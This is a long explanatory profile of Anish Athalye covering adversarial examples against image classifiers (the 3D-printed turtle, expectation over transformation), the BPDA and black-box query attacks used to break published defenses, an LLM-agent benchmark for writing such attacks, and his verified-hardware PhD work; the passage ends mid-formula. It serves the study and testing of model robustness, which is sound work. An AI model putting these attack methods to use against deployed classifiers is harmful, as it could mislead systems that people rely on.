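# Anish Athalye: adversarial machine learning, verified hardware and Cleanlab

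## Study at MIT, the style-transfer code and labsix (to 2017)

Anish Athalye is a computer scientist with three degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), most recently a doctorate in 2024. Machine learning researchers know him for his work on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly to make a model get them wrong, and especially for a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labeled as a rifle. His doctorate is in the formal verification of security hardware. He also co-founded Cleanlab, a data-quality company that Handshake acquired in January 2026.

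### From PRIMES to the master's degree

Athalye met his future doctoral supervisors, the MIT professors Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich, while he was in high school. He writes in the acknowledgments of his thesis, *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024), that they met through PRIMES, an MIT research program for school students. He then took their classes, worked as their teaching assistant, joined their lab as an undergraduate researcher and stayed on as their master's student. He received his bachelor's and master's degrees in 2017 and began his PhD under Kaashoek and Zeldovich.

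His master's thesis, *CoqIOA* (June 2017), is about distributed systems, programs that run on several machines at once and must handle failures of a machine or the network. Athalye argues that such systems are hard to design and hard to build without subtle bugs, and that formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a system meets a mathematical specification, is a promising remedy. He developed a version of input/output automata, a standard mathematical model of interacting components, for the proof-checking program Coq. A month later, he was publishing research on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make neural networks err.

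As an undergraduate, Athalye also wrote a good deal of software for other people to use. He helped organize HackMIT, a large student programming competition, and thought most ways of picking winners at such events were flawed. In *Designing a Better Judging System*, he pointed out that no single judge can look at all the entries. An earlier algorithm had worked for Blueprint, a 200-person event, but in *Implementing a Scalable Judging System* he estimated that it would need roughly three years to rank 300 teams. HackMIT drew about 1,000 people, so he built a faster system, Gavel, which works from comparisons between pairs of projects. According to its README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, HackMIT first used Gavel in 2015 and dozens of other events followed. His GitHub project list has several dozen more items, including Dotbot, which sets up a programmer's configuration files on a new computer,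 and Porcupine, which checks whether a distributed system has behaved consistently.

### neural-style and the input gradient

In December 2015 Athalye released neural-style, a program that redraws a photograph in the style of a painting and that led directly to his work on the turtle. It implements the method from *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015). Others had already written open-source versions, but in *An AI That Can Mimic Any Artist* Athalye described his as the first in TensorFlow, then Google's new library for neural networks.

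The program is easier to follow if you first know how an ordinary image classifier works. A classifier is a function that takes a grid of pixels, each with a number for red, green and blue, and returns a list of probabilities, one for each class it can assign, such as "tabby cat" or "rifle". It computes these probabilities through layers of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the classifier, a training program computes its error on a labeled picture, works backward through the layers to find how the error would change with each weight (backpropagation), and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

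The same backward calculation can run one step further, to the pixels. The result is the input gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each pixel would most increase a chosen quantity, such as the score of a wrong class. Anyone who has the input gradient can use it to change the picture instead of the weights.

That is how neural-style works. The network, which its makers trained to recognize objects, stays fixed throughout, and the program adjusts the pixels to bring down the sum of two losses. The content loss compares the new picture with the photograph inside the network. If $F_{ij}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $j$ in some layer for the new picture, and $P_{ij}$ is the same response for the photograph, then

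$$L_{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}(F_{ij} - P_{ij})^2.$$

Gatys and colleagues take this from a fairly late layer, where the responses still reflect which objects are present and how they are arranged but no longer fix the exact pixel values. For style they use the Gram matrix, $G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$, which measures how strongly filters $i$ and $j$ respond together. The sum runs over every position $k$ in the image, so the matrix retains texture and color and loses the layout. The style loss is the squared difference between the Gram matrices of the new picture and of the painting, added up over five layers. The total is

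$$L_{total} = \alpha L_{content} + \beta L_{style},$$

and the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ sets how much of the photograph survives. For their best-known pictures, among them a riverfront in Tübingen after Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, Gatys and colleagues set it to one thousandth or one ten-thousandth. They began from random noise and followed the gradient until the noise had turned into the picture.

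Athalye's version differs slightly from that of Gatys and colleagues. TensorFlow lacked the optimizer they had used, so he chose Adam instead, which may need more tuning. The README, preserved in full in mugurm's copy of *neural-style*, gives a default of 1,000 steps. For a 512-by-512-pixel image, these took about a minute on a good graphics card of the time and an hour on an ordinary processor. He also tried the program on video. Frames processed separately came out jarringly different from one another, so he started each frame from the finished version of the previous one, which kept the sequence steady and saved time.

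Logan Engstrom, a fellow MIT student, wrote a second program, fast-style-transfer, which is easy to mistake for Athalye's. Athalye's GitHub list includes neural-style but not fast-style-transfer. *Fast Style Transfer in TensorFlow* (Engstrom, 2016) describes training a separate network for each style, which takes four to six hours. The trained network then converts any photograph in a single forward pass of about a tenth of a second, without optimizing each picture as neural-style does. Engstrom credits Athalye with advice and access to a graphics processor, without which the project "could not have happened", and adds that some of the code came from neural-style. The two were already helping each other in 2016, a year before they published together.

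### From a painting to a wrong label

Changing only the loss turns the style-transfer procedure into an attack. Instead of making an image resemble a photograph and a painting, the attacker maximizes the probability of a wrong class. Athalye explained this in July 2017 in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, a tutorial with runnable code. He attacked Inception v3, a Google image classifier that sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. He started with a picture of a cat and arbitrarily chose guacamole as the wrong class.

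The attack repeats two steps. It moves the current picture $\hat{x}$ a short way along the input gradient of $\log P(\text{guacamole} \mid \hat{x})$, then pulls back any color value that differs from the original by more than a limit $\epsilon$. Athalye set $\epsilon$ to 2/255, so no value could change by more than 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which people do not notice. The loss in his printed log is the negative logarithm of the guacamole probability, and it corresponds to a probability of about 1.5 percent after ten iterations, 56 percent after twenty and above 99 percent after a hundred. Such a small change has a large effect because it acts on all 268,203 numbers in Inception v3's input at once, and the gradient gives the useful direction for each.

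All this requires the network's weights. An attack with full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack, and the cat and the turtle are both examples. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, so they have to estimate the gradient or do without it.

The guacamole cat attack stopped working when Athalye rotated the picture by 22.5 degrees. In the summer of 2017, some researchers thought this fragility meant that adversarial examples would not matter much outside the laboratory.

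### labsix and the stop-sign study

Researchers disagreed about how dangerous adversarial examples were. In February 2017, OpenAI argued in *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* that they were a concrete AI safety problem that researchers could address in the short term. That July, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car sees a stop sign from many distances and angles as it approaches, and that a perturbation that works from one spot will fail from most others.

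Their experiment used 180 photographs of stop signs taken from the passenger window of a car. They attacked YOLO, a detector that finds and names objects, and their own traffic-sign classifier. They printed the altered signs on office paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. With the iterative attack on YOLO, the detector found none of the altered signs as digital crops. It found 29 percent of the altered prints and 65 percent of the clean ones from 0.5 meters. The attack had almost no effect from 1.5 meters, where YOLO found 27 percent of the altered prints and 28 percent of the clean ones.

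In one row of their results, however, the simplest attack on the sign classifier grew stronger with distance. At short range, the classifier recognized attacked prints correctly 47 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for clean prints. At long range, the rates were 7 and 30 percent. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's coarser pattern, which a distant camera can still pick up. Their data therefore support the view that each of these attacks has a distance at which it works best. None of the attacks was designed to work from several distances, and Lu and colleagues leave open whether one could build an example that works under most viewing conditions, although the paper's title makes a stronger claim.

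On July 17, 2017, Athalye published *Robust adversarial inputs* on OpenAI's site as sole author, disputing "a claim from last week" about self-driving cars. He conceded that rescaling could undo an adversarial image. Inception v3 had labeled a picture of a cat a desktop computer, and zooming by a factor of 1.002 was enough to restore the right label. But when he optimized the picture against many randomly rescaled copies at once, it kept its wrong label at every scale he had targeted. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the procedure made the picture resist those changes too.

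The three-dimensional work began, according to MIT News' *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?*, when Andrew Ilyas read about a study claiming that multiple viewpoints would cancel out an attack and thought, "there's no way that's true!" He, Athalye, Engstrom and Jessy Lin met at the MIT Student Center and planned an experiment to refute it. The article does not name the study, but its description fits the stop-sign paper, which the group's own paper cites for the same claim. They called themselves labsix, after Course 6, MIT's number for electrical engineering and computer science. MIT News calls the name a pseudonym, but they signed the work with their own names, gave labsix as an affiliation and had no professor as a co-author.

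*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), the paper that came out of this work, is by Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kevin Kwok, who had just finished his bachelor's degree. Lin is not an author, but according to labsix's *Papers*, she co-wrote the group's second paper, on black-box attacks, in 2018. Athalye, Engstrom and Ilyas are marked as equal contributors and listed alphabetically, so Athalye's name coming first doesn't show that he contributed more. Only the July post can be credited to him alone, and it already had the central idea in two dimensions.

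### Expectation over transformation

The group named that idea expectation over transformation, or EOT. An ordinary attack looks for a picture $x'$ close to the original $x$ that maximizes $\log P(y \mid x')$, the log-probability of the wrong class $y$. It assumes that the classifier will receive exactly $x'$. In the physical world the classifier receives $t(x')$, where $t$ stands for whatever happened on the way: the angle, the light, the noise in the camera. The attacker cannot know $t$ in advance but can choose a distribution $T$ of likely ones and optimize for the average:

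$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon.$$

The logarithm approaches minus infinity as a probability nears zero, so a pattern that fails from a few angles gets a poor score even if it works very well from most others. This pushes the optimization to improve the pattern at the angles where it fails.

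The constraint has also changed. The distance $d$ now applies after the transformation, to the images that reach the classifier. For a flat picture this makes little difference. For an object it is the sensible choice, because $x$ is then the texture, a flat sheet of color that wraps around the shape, and nobody looks at the sheet. Athalye and colleagues measured $d$ in LAB, a color space in which equal distances look roughly equal to people. In practice they swapped the hard limit for a penalty with weight $\lambda$ and minimized

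$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[-\log P(y \mid t(x')) + \lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2^2\big].$$

The program can't compute this average exactly, but it only needs an estimate of the gradient. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the program draws a few new random transformations, computes the gradient through each, and uses the mean to update the image. In the cat tutorial, Athalye used ten random rotations per step, between 45 degrees one way and 45 the other. After 300 steps, Inception v3 labeled the cat guacamole across the whole range, though he had also raised the limit on the change from 2/255 to 8/255.

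Solid objects add a difficulty, because the gradient has to pass through the rendering, the computation that turns a shape and its texture into an image from a given viewpoint. Renderers are complicated programs and differentiating one directly is unpleasant. The group's way around this was to fix the shape and the pose first. With those settled, each pixel of the image is a weighted mix of a few points on the texture, or else background, and the entire rendering collapses to

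$$t(x) = Mx + b,$$

where $M$ is a large matrix, mostly zeros, that records which texture points land on which pixels, and $b$ is the background. They let a standard renderer work out $M$ for each random pose. To carry the input gradient from the image back to the texture one then multiplies by the transpose of $M$. Only the coloring of the object ever changes.

### The turtle and the baseball

The group tested the method in simulation before printing anything. They gave each of the first 1,000 images in the ImageNet validation set a random wrong class as its target and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4 percent of the time on average. For simulated solid objects, the average was 84.0 percent over 100 textures in the late 2017 draft, with a long tail of textures that did much worse. The final version, published at the International Conference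 on Machine Learning in 2018, extends the test to 200 textures.

The group found that the color accuracy of commercial 3D printing varied from one print to the next, so they treated printing error as another random transformation, scaling each color channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3. They also allowed for lighting that could halve or double the brightness, and for the object facing any direction. According to Vice's *Researcher*, the work took more than 1,000 hours over six weeks.

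They printed a turtle with "rifle" as its random target and a baseball with "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each from a variety of viewpoints. These are the rates in the final version:

| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target: rifle) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target: espresso) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier correctly labeled prints of the same two models with their normal coloring every time. Many of the photographs in the middle column got labels close to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the classifier often labeled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The pattern had evidently moved the image toward the target class even when it didn't produce the target label.

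labsix's announcement, *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), overstated the results in the table. It said the turtle was classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball as an espresso "at every angle", but this happened in 82 of 100 photographs of the turtle and 59 of 100 of the baseball. The viewpoints were also not a random sample. The photographers walked around the objects and moved them up and down, and the final version of the paper does not call this procedure random.

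The method has other limits. The attack was white-box and targeted one classifier, whose weights anyone could download. EOT offers no guarantee for conditions outside the distribution the attacker chose, and it fails if that distribution is too wide or the permitted change too small. Some of the objects are visibly altered, though a person would still recognize them. *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, a news item from Athalye's laboratory, MIT CSAIL, reports the team's caution that it had no evidence of anyone using such objects, which were tedious and expensive to make. In the same item, Athalye concluded more broadly that the work "clearly shows that something is broken with how neural networks work."

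Two objects and one network are weak evidence about neural networks in general, but they are enough to refute the claim that a change of viewpoint defeats physical attacks, since that takes only one good counterexample. Kurakin and colleagues had photographed adversarial printouts roughly head-on in 2016, and Sharif and colleagues had made spectacle frames that misled a face recognition system, also from the front. The turtle extended this work to a solid object that kept its wrong label as the camera moved around it.

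It did not settle the question about cars, since Inception v3 only names what is in a picture and a car's software must first find the sign. Unexpectedly, the examples that fooled detectors came from Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), three of the four people who wrote the stop-sign paper. In December 2017 their *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* reported examples that defeated YOLO and a second detector. The changes had to be large, but some of the examples were physical objects. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, reviewed a decade of attacks and defenses and still counted such inputs as a huge risk for automated driving.

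EOT was also useful against defenses. Several groups had proposed protecting classifiers by randomly transforming each input before classifying it. An attacker using EOT already averages over random transformations, and can include the defender's transformations in that average. Athalye did this in 2018 with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

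## Testing published defenses with Carlini and Wagner, 2018 to 2019

Carlini was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and, according to his website, Wagner was his advisor. In 2017 the two bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine newly published defenses and defeated seven, six completely and one partially. The paper won a best paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It lists Athalye and Carlini as equal contributors but does not specify what each did. One of its three attack techniques, EOT, came from Athalye's earlier research.

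### Nine defenses from one conference

The three took their sample from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They included the accepted defenses presented as secure against white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. They left out two papers with provable guarantees and one whose defense was presented as secure only against black-box attacks. Because they did not choose papers for looking weak, their count of failures is fair evidence about the state of the field that year.

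Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked each defense under the conditions specified in its paper, chiefly the limit on how much an attacker could change the image. An attack that ignores this limit can fool almost any classifier, so its success would not refute the defense's claim.

They measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, with a stated limit on how much the attack may change each input. The result is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as correct only if every attack fails on it. If one attack fools half of the test images and a second fools the other half, robust accuracy is zero, although either attack alone would give 50 percent.

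| Defense | Dataset | Limit | Accuracy its authors reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (average) | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | none (a detector) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | one-step attacks only | 0% |
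| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (average) | 70% to over 95%, by model | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | not disproved | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs in ten classes, and MNIST contains handwritten digits. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The two limits marked "average" apply to the root-mean-square change over the whole image, and the others apply to each pixel separately. The undefended networks' accuracy on unaltered images was 95 percent for CIFAR-10, 78 percent for ImageNet and 99.3 percent for MNIST.

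The first seven defenses in the table have what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. These defenses make input gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. An iterative attack then moves in unhelpful directions or not at all, and testers may mistake its failure for robustness. Obfuscated gradients come in three kinds, each with its own countermeasure.

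### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defense contains a step with no useful derivative. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) counters this by running the defense unchanged but replacing that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

A defense might round every pixel value to one decimal place to try to remove small perturbations. For example, the two-pixel image $x = (0.52, 0.38)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.4)$. If a classifier gives the wrong class a score of $s(z) = 3z_1 - 2z_2$ and chooses that class when the score exceeds 0.9, the rounded image scores 0.7 and is labeled correctly. Changing the first pixel from 0.52 to 0.521 leaves its rounded value at 0.5, so the score doesn't change. A similarly small change to the second pixel has no effect either. The true input gradient is therefore $(0, 0)$, so an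 attack that follows it never changes the image.

BPDA keeps the rounding on the way forward. On the way back it treats rounding as if it had left the image alone, which is reasonable because the rounded image is close to the original. Writing $g$ for the rounding step,

$$\nabla_x\, s(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z\, s(z)\big|_{z = g(x)} = (3, -2).$$

The attacker should therefore brighten the first pixel and darken the second. With steps of 0.012 and a limit of 0.031, the image moves to $(0.532, 0.368)$ and then to $(0.544, 0.356)$, both of which still round to $(0.5, 0.4)$. The third step reaches the limit at $(0.551, 0.349)$, which rounds to $(0.6, 0.3)$. The score rises to 1.2, and the classifier gets the image wrong.

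If an attacker also dropped the rounding from the forward pass, they would see a score of 0.92 after the second step and stop, even though the defended classifier still labels the image correctly. Athalye and colleagues had the same problem in practice when they used the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes. The attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

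Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues proposed it in *Thermometer Encoding* and reported that it significantly increased robustness. When they combined it with adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made during training, they measured 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the original attack, then replaced the jumps in the encoding with ramps when computing gradients. This lowered accuracy to 30 percent, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding. The combined model had not learned to resist a strong attack because it had trained against a weak one.

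Guo and colleagues tried defending classifiers with input transformations, including cropping, JPEG compression and "quilting", which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean ones. BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in was enough to defeat JPEG compression. Quilting is also random, so defeating it required both BPDA and EOT. The attack made the classifier give the wrong class the attacker had chosen every time. Guo and colleagues suggested in private correspondence that the defense might be stronger when the attacker doesn't know the exact quilting process. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than white-box security.

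Ma and colleagues objected instead that they had not intended their local intrinsic dimensionality method as a defense. The method flags suspicious inputs by how far they lie from their neighbors inside the network. However, they had reported that an attack designed to evade it failed. Athalye and colleagues evaded it without BPDA by making adversarial examples that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. The method passed 97 percent of these as benign, compared with 98 percent of ordinary images. Without this method, the count of defenses with obfuscated gradients would be six of eight instead of seven of nine.

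### Random defenses and very deep ones

Some defenses make a random choice each time they classify an image, so the gradient for one choice is a poor guide to the next. Athalye and colleagues call this a stochastic gradient, and EOT handles it by averaging over many choices. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, randomly switches off parts of the network. Its original evaluation used only single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero by averaging ten gradients at each of many steps and fixing a division by numbers close to zero.

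Xie and colleagues defended a classifier by resizing each image at random and padding it with zeros. They had considered an attack over a larger set of random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". EOT needs only a few samples per step, and it reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times it was run.

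The remaining two defenses clean the image with a long loop of computation before classifying it. Working backward through so many steps makes the gradient shrink toward zero or grow out of control. The paper avoids this problem through reparameterization. If the cleaning step $g$ leaves certain images unchanged, the attacker looks for a function $h$ that produces only such images, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and optimizes $z$ instead of the pixels. The attacker then doesn't have to compute gradients through the loop.

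Reparameterization, the third technique, has the least support of the three. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead against PixelDefend. They tried reparameterization on Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that a generator network can produce, and found adversarial examples among the generator's own images. Those examples would defeat a version of the defense that found the nearest image exactly. The actual Defense-GAN finds it only approximately, which changed the examples enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45 percent of the time, so they count the defense as only partly broken.

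### Warning signs, and the defense that held

Several of the original papers already contained evidence of trouble. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect hidden gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attack is stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker knows more. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 80 percent under its authors' white-box attack and 67 percent on adversarial examples made for another model.
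- An attack with no limit on the change fails to reach 100 percent success. On Defense-GAN such an attack fooled the weakest model 30 percent of the time.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

They caution that these signs may not catch every case.

Adversarial training showed none of them. In the version by Madry and colleagues, training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that solve

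$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the most harmful change $\delta$ within the limit, and the outer minimum adjusts the network to withstand it. An ordinary gradient attack sometimes works on the finished model, which indicates that its gradients are sound. Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below what Madry and colleagues had claimed. The claims for cascade adversarial training, a related method, also held up, though they were much weaker.

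Even the best of the nine defenses succeeded on only 47 percent of the test images. Athalye and colleagues add that the method was hard to scale to ImageNet and gives limited protection when an attacker measures the change to an image in another way. Only four of the nine papers had released complete code, so the three researchers reimplemented the defenses, which could in principle have produced weak copies. However, they reproduced the original figures for thermometer encoding and the input transformations before breaking them.

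### More attacks in 2018

In April 2018, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) tested the two white-box defenses presented at that year's main computer vision conference. The attacks reduced the accuracy of both to 0 percent on ImageNet without changing any pixel by more than 4/255, a tighter limit than either defense had used. One defense, Pixel Deflection, swaps random pixels for their neighbors, which Athalye and Carlini got around with BPDA. The other cleans the image with a neural network, and breaking it required no new technique. The paper that proposed it had called its white-box attacks "oblivious", meaning that the attacker does not know about the defense, and cited Carlini and Wagner for the term. Athalye and Carlini replied that Carlini and Wagner had defined such a weak attacker only to show that some defenses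 failed even against it, and that any serious attacker would allow for a defense.

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed a variation on adversarial training that pushes a network to give similar raw class scores, or logits, to an image and its adversarial version. They reported the best white-box accuracy to date, 27.9 percent on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 16/255. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye measured the defense's accuracy at 0.6 percent. Raising the number of attack steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly, and their own attack ran for up to 1,000 steps. The defense had made the loss bumpier around each image, which slowed the attack but did not stop it.

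Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from different, unreleased models. The 0.6 percent therefore applies to the released models. The two groups also disagreed about Athalye's earlier advice to use targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong class, on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues had tested only targeted attacks and cited this advice. Engstrom and colleagues answered that it was for people demonstrating attacks, who should take on the harder task of causing a specific error. Defenders face a harder test when any wrong label counts as a successful attack.

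A company can also deny attackers the gradient by keeping its model private. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, the labsix paper with Athalye and Lin as equal co-authors, estimated the gradient from the model's answers. Their program adds a random pattern $u_i$ to the image, subtracts the same pattern from it, and compares the two probabilities of the target class:

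$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,\big[P(y \mid x + \sigma u_i) - P(y \mid x - \sigma u_i)\big].$$

The attack approximates the gradient by averaging patterns added to the image, each weighted by how much it raises the probability of the chosen wrong label. With no pixel value changed by more than 0.05, it made Inception v3 give that label for 99.2 percent of images, at a median of 11,550 queries. When the model returned only its top class and score, the attack succeeded on 93.6 percent of images with 49,624 queries. When the model returned only a label, the attack measured how well the label withstood random noise and used that in place of a score. This worked for 90 percent of images but took 2.7 million queries. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that Clarifai then charged for its image classifier, the first version would cost about $28 per image and the last about $6,500.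 Ilyas and colleagues also produced a targeted adversarial example for Google's commercial Cloud Vision service.

### Advice, and whether researchers took it

Carlini (2018) recalls in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that the ICML award came with a second talk, which consisted entirely of advice on testing defenses. The advice grew into a paper with nine authors, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). The nine listed their names by contribution to the text, and Athalye came second. Goodfellow, who co-authored the papers on both thermometer encoding and adversarial logit pairing, was also an author, as were Kurakin and Madry.

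Carlini and colleagues ask the designer of a defense to begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change, because without one no experiment can contradict the claim. The method must be public, but the designer may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. The designer must then try to break the finished defense with adaptive attacks, which are built for that particular defense. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defenses. An attacker who exceeds the limit stated in the threat model may learn something useful but has not broken the defense.

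Researchers quickly adopted the form of this advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, working without Athalye, reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen recent defenses they selected. Many researchers had tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it to their own. One of the thirteen defenses was designed to mask its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. The researchers behind twelve of the defenses accepted that the attacks worked, and those behind the other did not reply.

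RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, has turned the 2018 findings into entry rules. It accepts only defenses that have generally non-zero input gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop. These conditions closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. According to its README, the rules exist because defenses that break them often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, unless they come with provable guarantees.

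Peer review has been less reliable. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) examines a defense that a leading security conference had accepted. The defense claimed over 60 percent accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change every pixel by 0.5. No classifier can do that, because changes of that size can turn every image into the same uniform gray, and a model that always receives the same picture can get only one digit in ten right. The evaluation code applied BPDA where it did not belong, and Carlini reduced the defense's accuracy to zero by editing one line of that code. A revised version left out BPDA where the attack needed it. A one-line change also broke the third version. The same conference had accepted another paper with impossible figures the year before.

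Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models could do so. They identified a varied set of 211 defenses with public code but could run the code from only 46 papers, often because the software libraries were out of date. Those papers contained 51 implementations. An agent had to write its own attack on each one and at least halve the defended model's accuracy. The best agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 11 of the 51, and on 13 of another 24 that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises.

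These results show that a program using models of early 2025 could already carry out some adaptive attacks by itself, though halving the accuracy of a possibly simplified copy of a defense is not a definitive break. The agent got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22, but for 9 of those 22 it could not get even a single-step gradient attack to work. In one case it had replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction.

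## The PhD on verified security hardware, 2017 to 2024

Athalye did his doctorate in computer systems, not machine learning. He worked in MIT's Parallel and Distributed Operating Systems group (PDOS) under Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who had also supervised his master's. He submitted his thesis in August 2024, and it is officially dated September 2024. MIT News lists him as "PhD '23", a year too early, in a clip about Cleanlab, which he co-founded during the PhD.

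An attack can show that a defense fails, as Athalye's attacks with Carlini and Wagner did in 2018, but a failed attack does not show that a system is secure. Formal verification can come much closer to showing that, because a computer-checked proof covers every possible input, as long as its assumptions are true.

Athalye applied it to hardware security modules (HSMs), separate devices that hold secrets and perform a few operations with them, such as signing. Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates for websites, keeps its signing key in one. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use HSMs to limit how often someone can guess the PIN that protects a cloud backup. Athalye also counts USB security keys and the iPhone's secure enclave processor as HSMs, which brings the number in use to billions. An attacker who takes over the computer attached to an HSM can send commands to the HSM but can't read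 its memory.

The device may still leak secrets through how long its computations take. This kind of leak is called a timing side channel, and it can come from any layer of the system. A programmer may write a password check that stops at the first wrong character. A compiler may add a branch that depends on a secret, as Clang did when compiling the encryption scheme Kyber. Some processors, including the ARM Cortex-M3, multiply certain numbers more slowly than others. An ordinary proof of correctness misses all of these leaks because the device still gives the right answer.

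Athalye's thesis builds on three conference papers. All three list their authors alphabetically, but MIT CSAIL's *How hardware wallets could transform computer security* calls him the lead author of the 2019 paper, and the ideas in the other two are the main contributions of his thesis.

### Notary: erasing everything between applications

In *Notary* (2019), Athalye, Belay and colleagues designed a device like a USB stick with a small display and buttons. People would do everyday work on an ordinary computer, which might be infected, and use the device to approve important steps such as sending Bitcoin or deleting a backup.

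Similar devices, called hardware wallets, were already on sale. The Ledger wallet had 84 approved applications, 55 of them published by outside developers. The applications shared a processor and memory, and the wallet relied on its kernel, the core of its operating system, to keep them apart. A bug in that kernel let one application read 16 kilobytes of another's memory.

Notary divides the work among three chips, each with its own processor and memory. One runs the kernel and stores the keys, one runs the current application and controls the display and buttons, and one handles USB. Only one application runs at a time. Before another can start, the kernel chip resets the other two, which clear their contents and load the new program. Athalye and colleagues call this reset-based switching.

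A processor's reset signal is not enough, because it leaves old values in many registers. Even switching off the power can leave data in memory for minutes. Notary therefore runs a cleaning program immediately after each reset, and the team proved that this program clears everything on the application chip. Let $s$ be the chip's entire state, including memory and any internal registers that software can't see, and let $i_0$ be the fixed signals on its inputs. The property they proved, deterministic start, is

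$$\exists s_f\;\forall s:\quad \mathrm{run}\big(\mathrm{reset}(s, i_0),\; i_0^{\,n}\big) = s_f.$$

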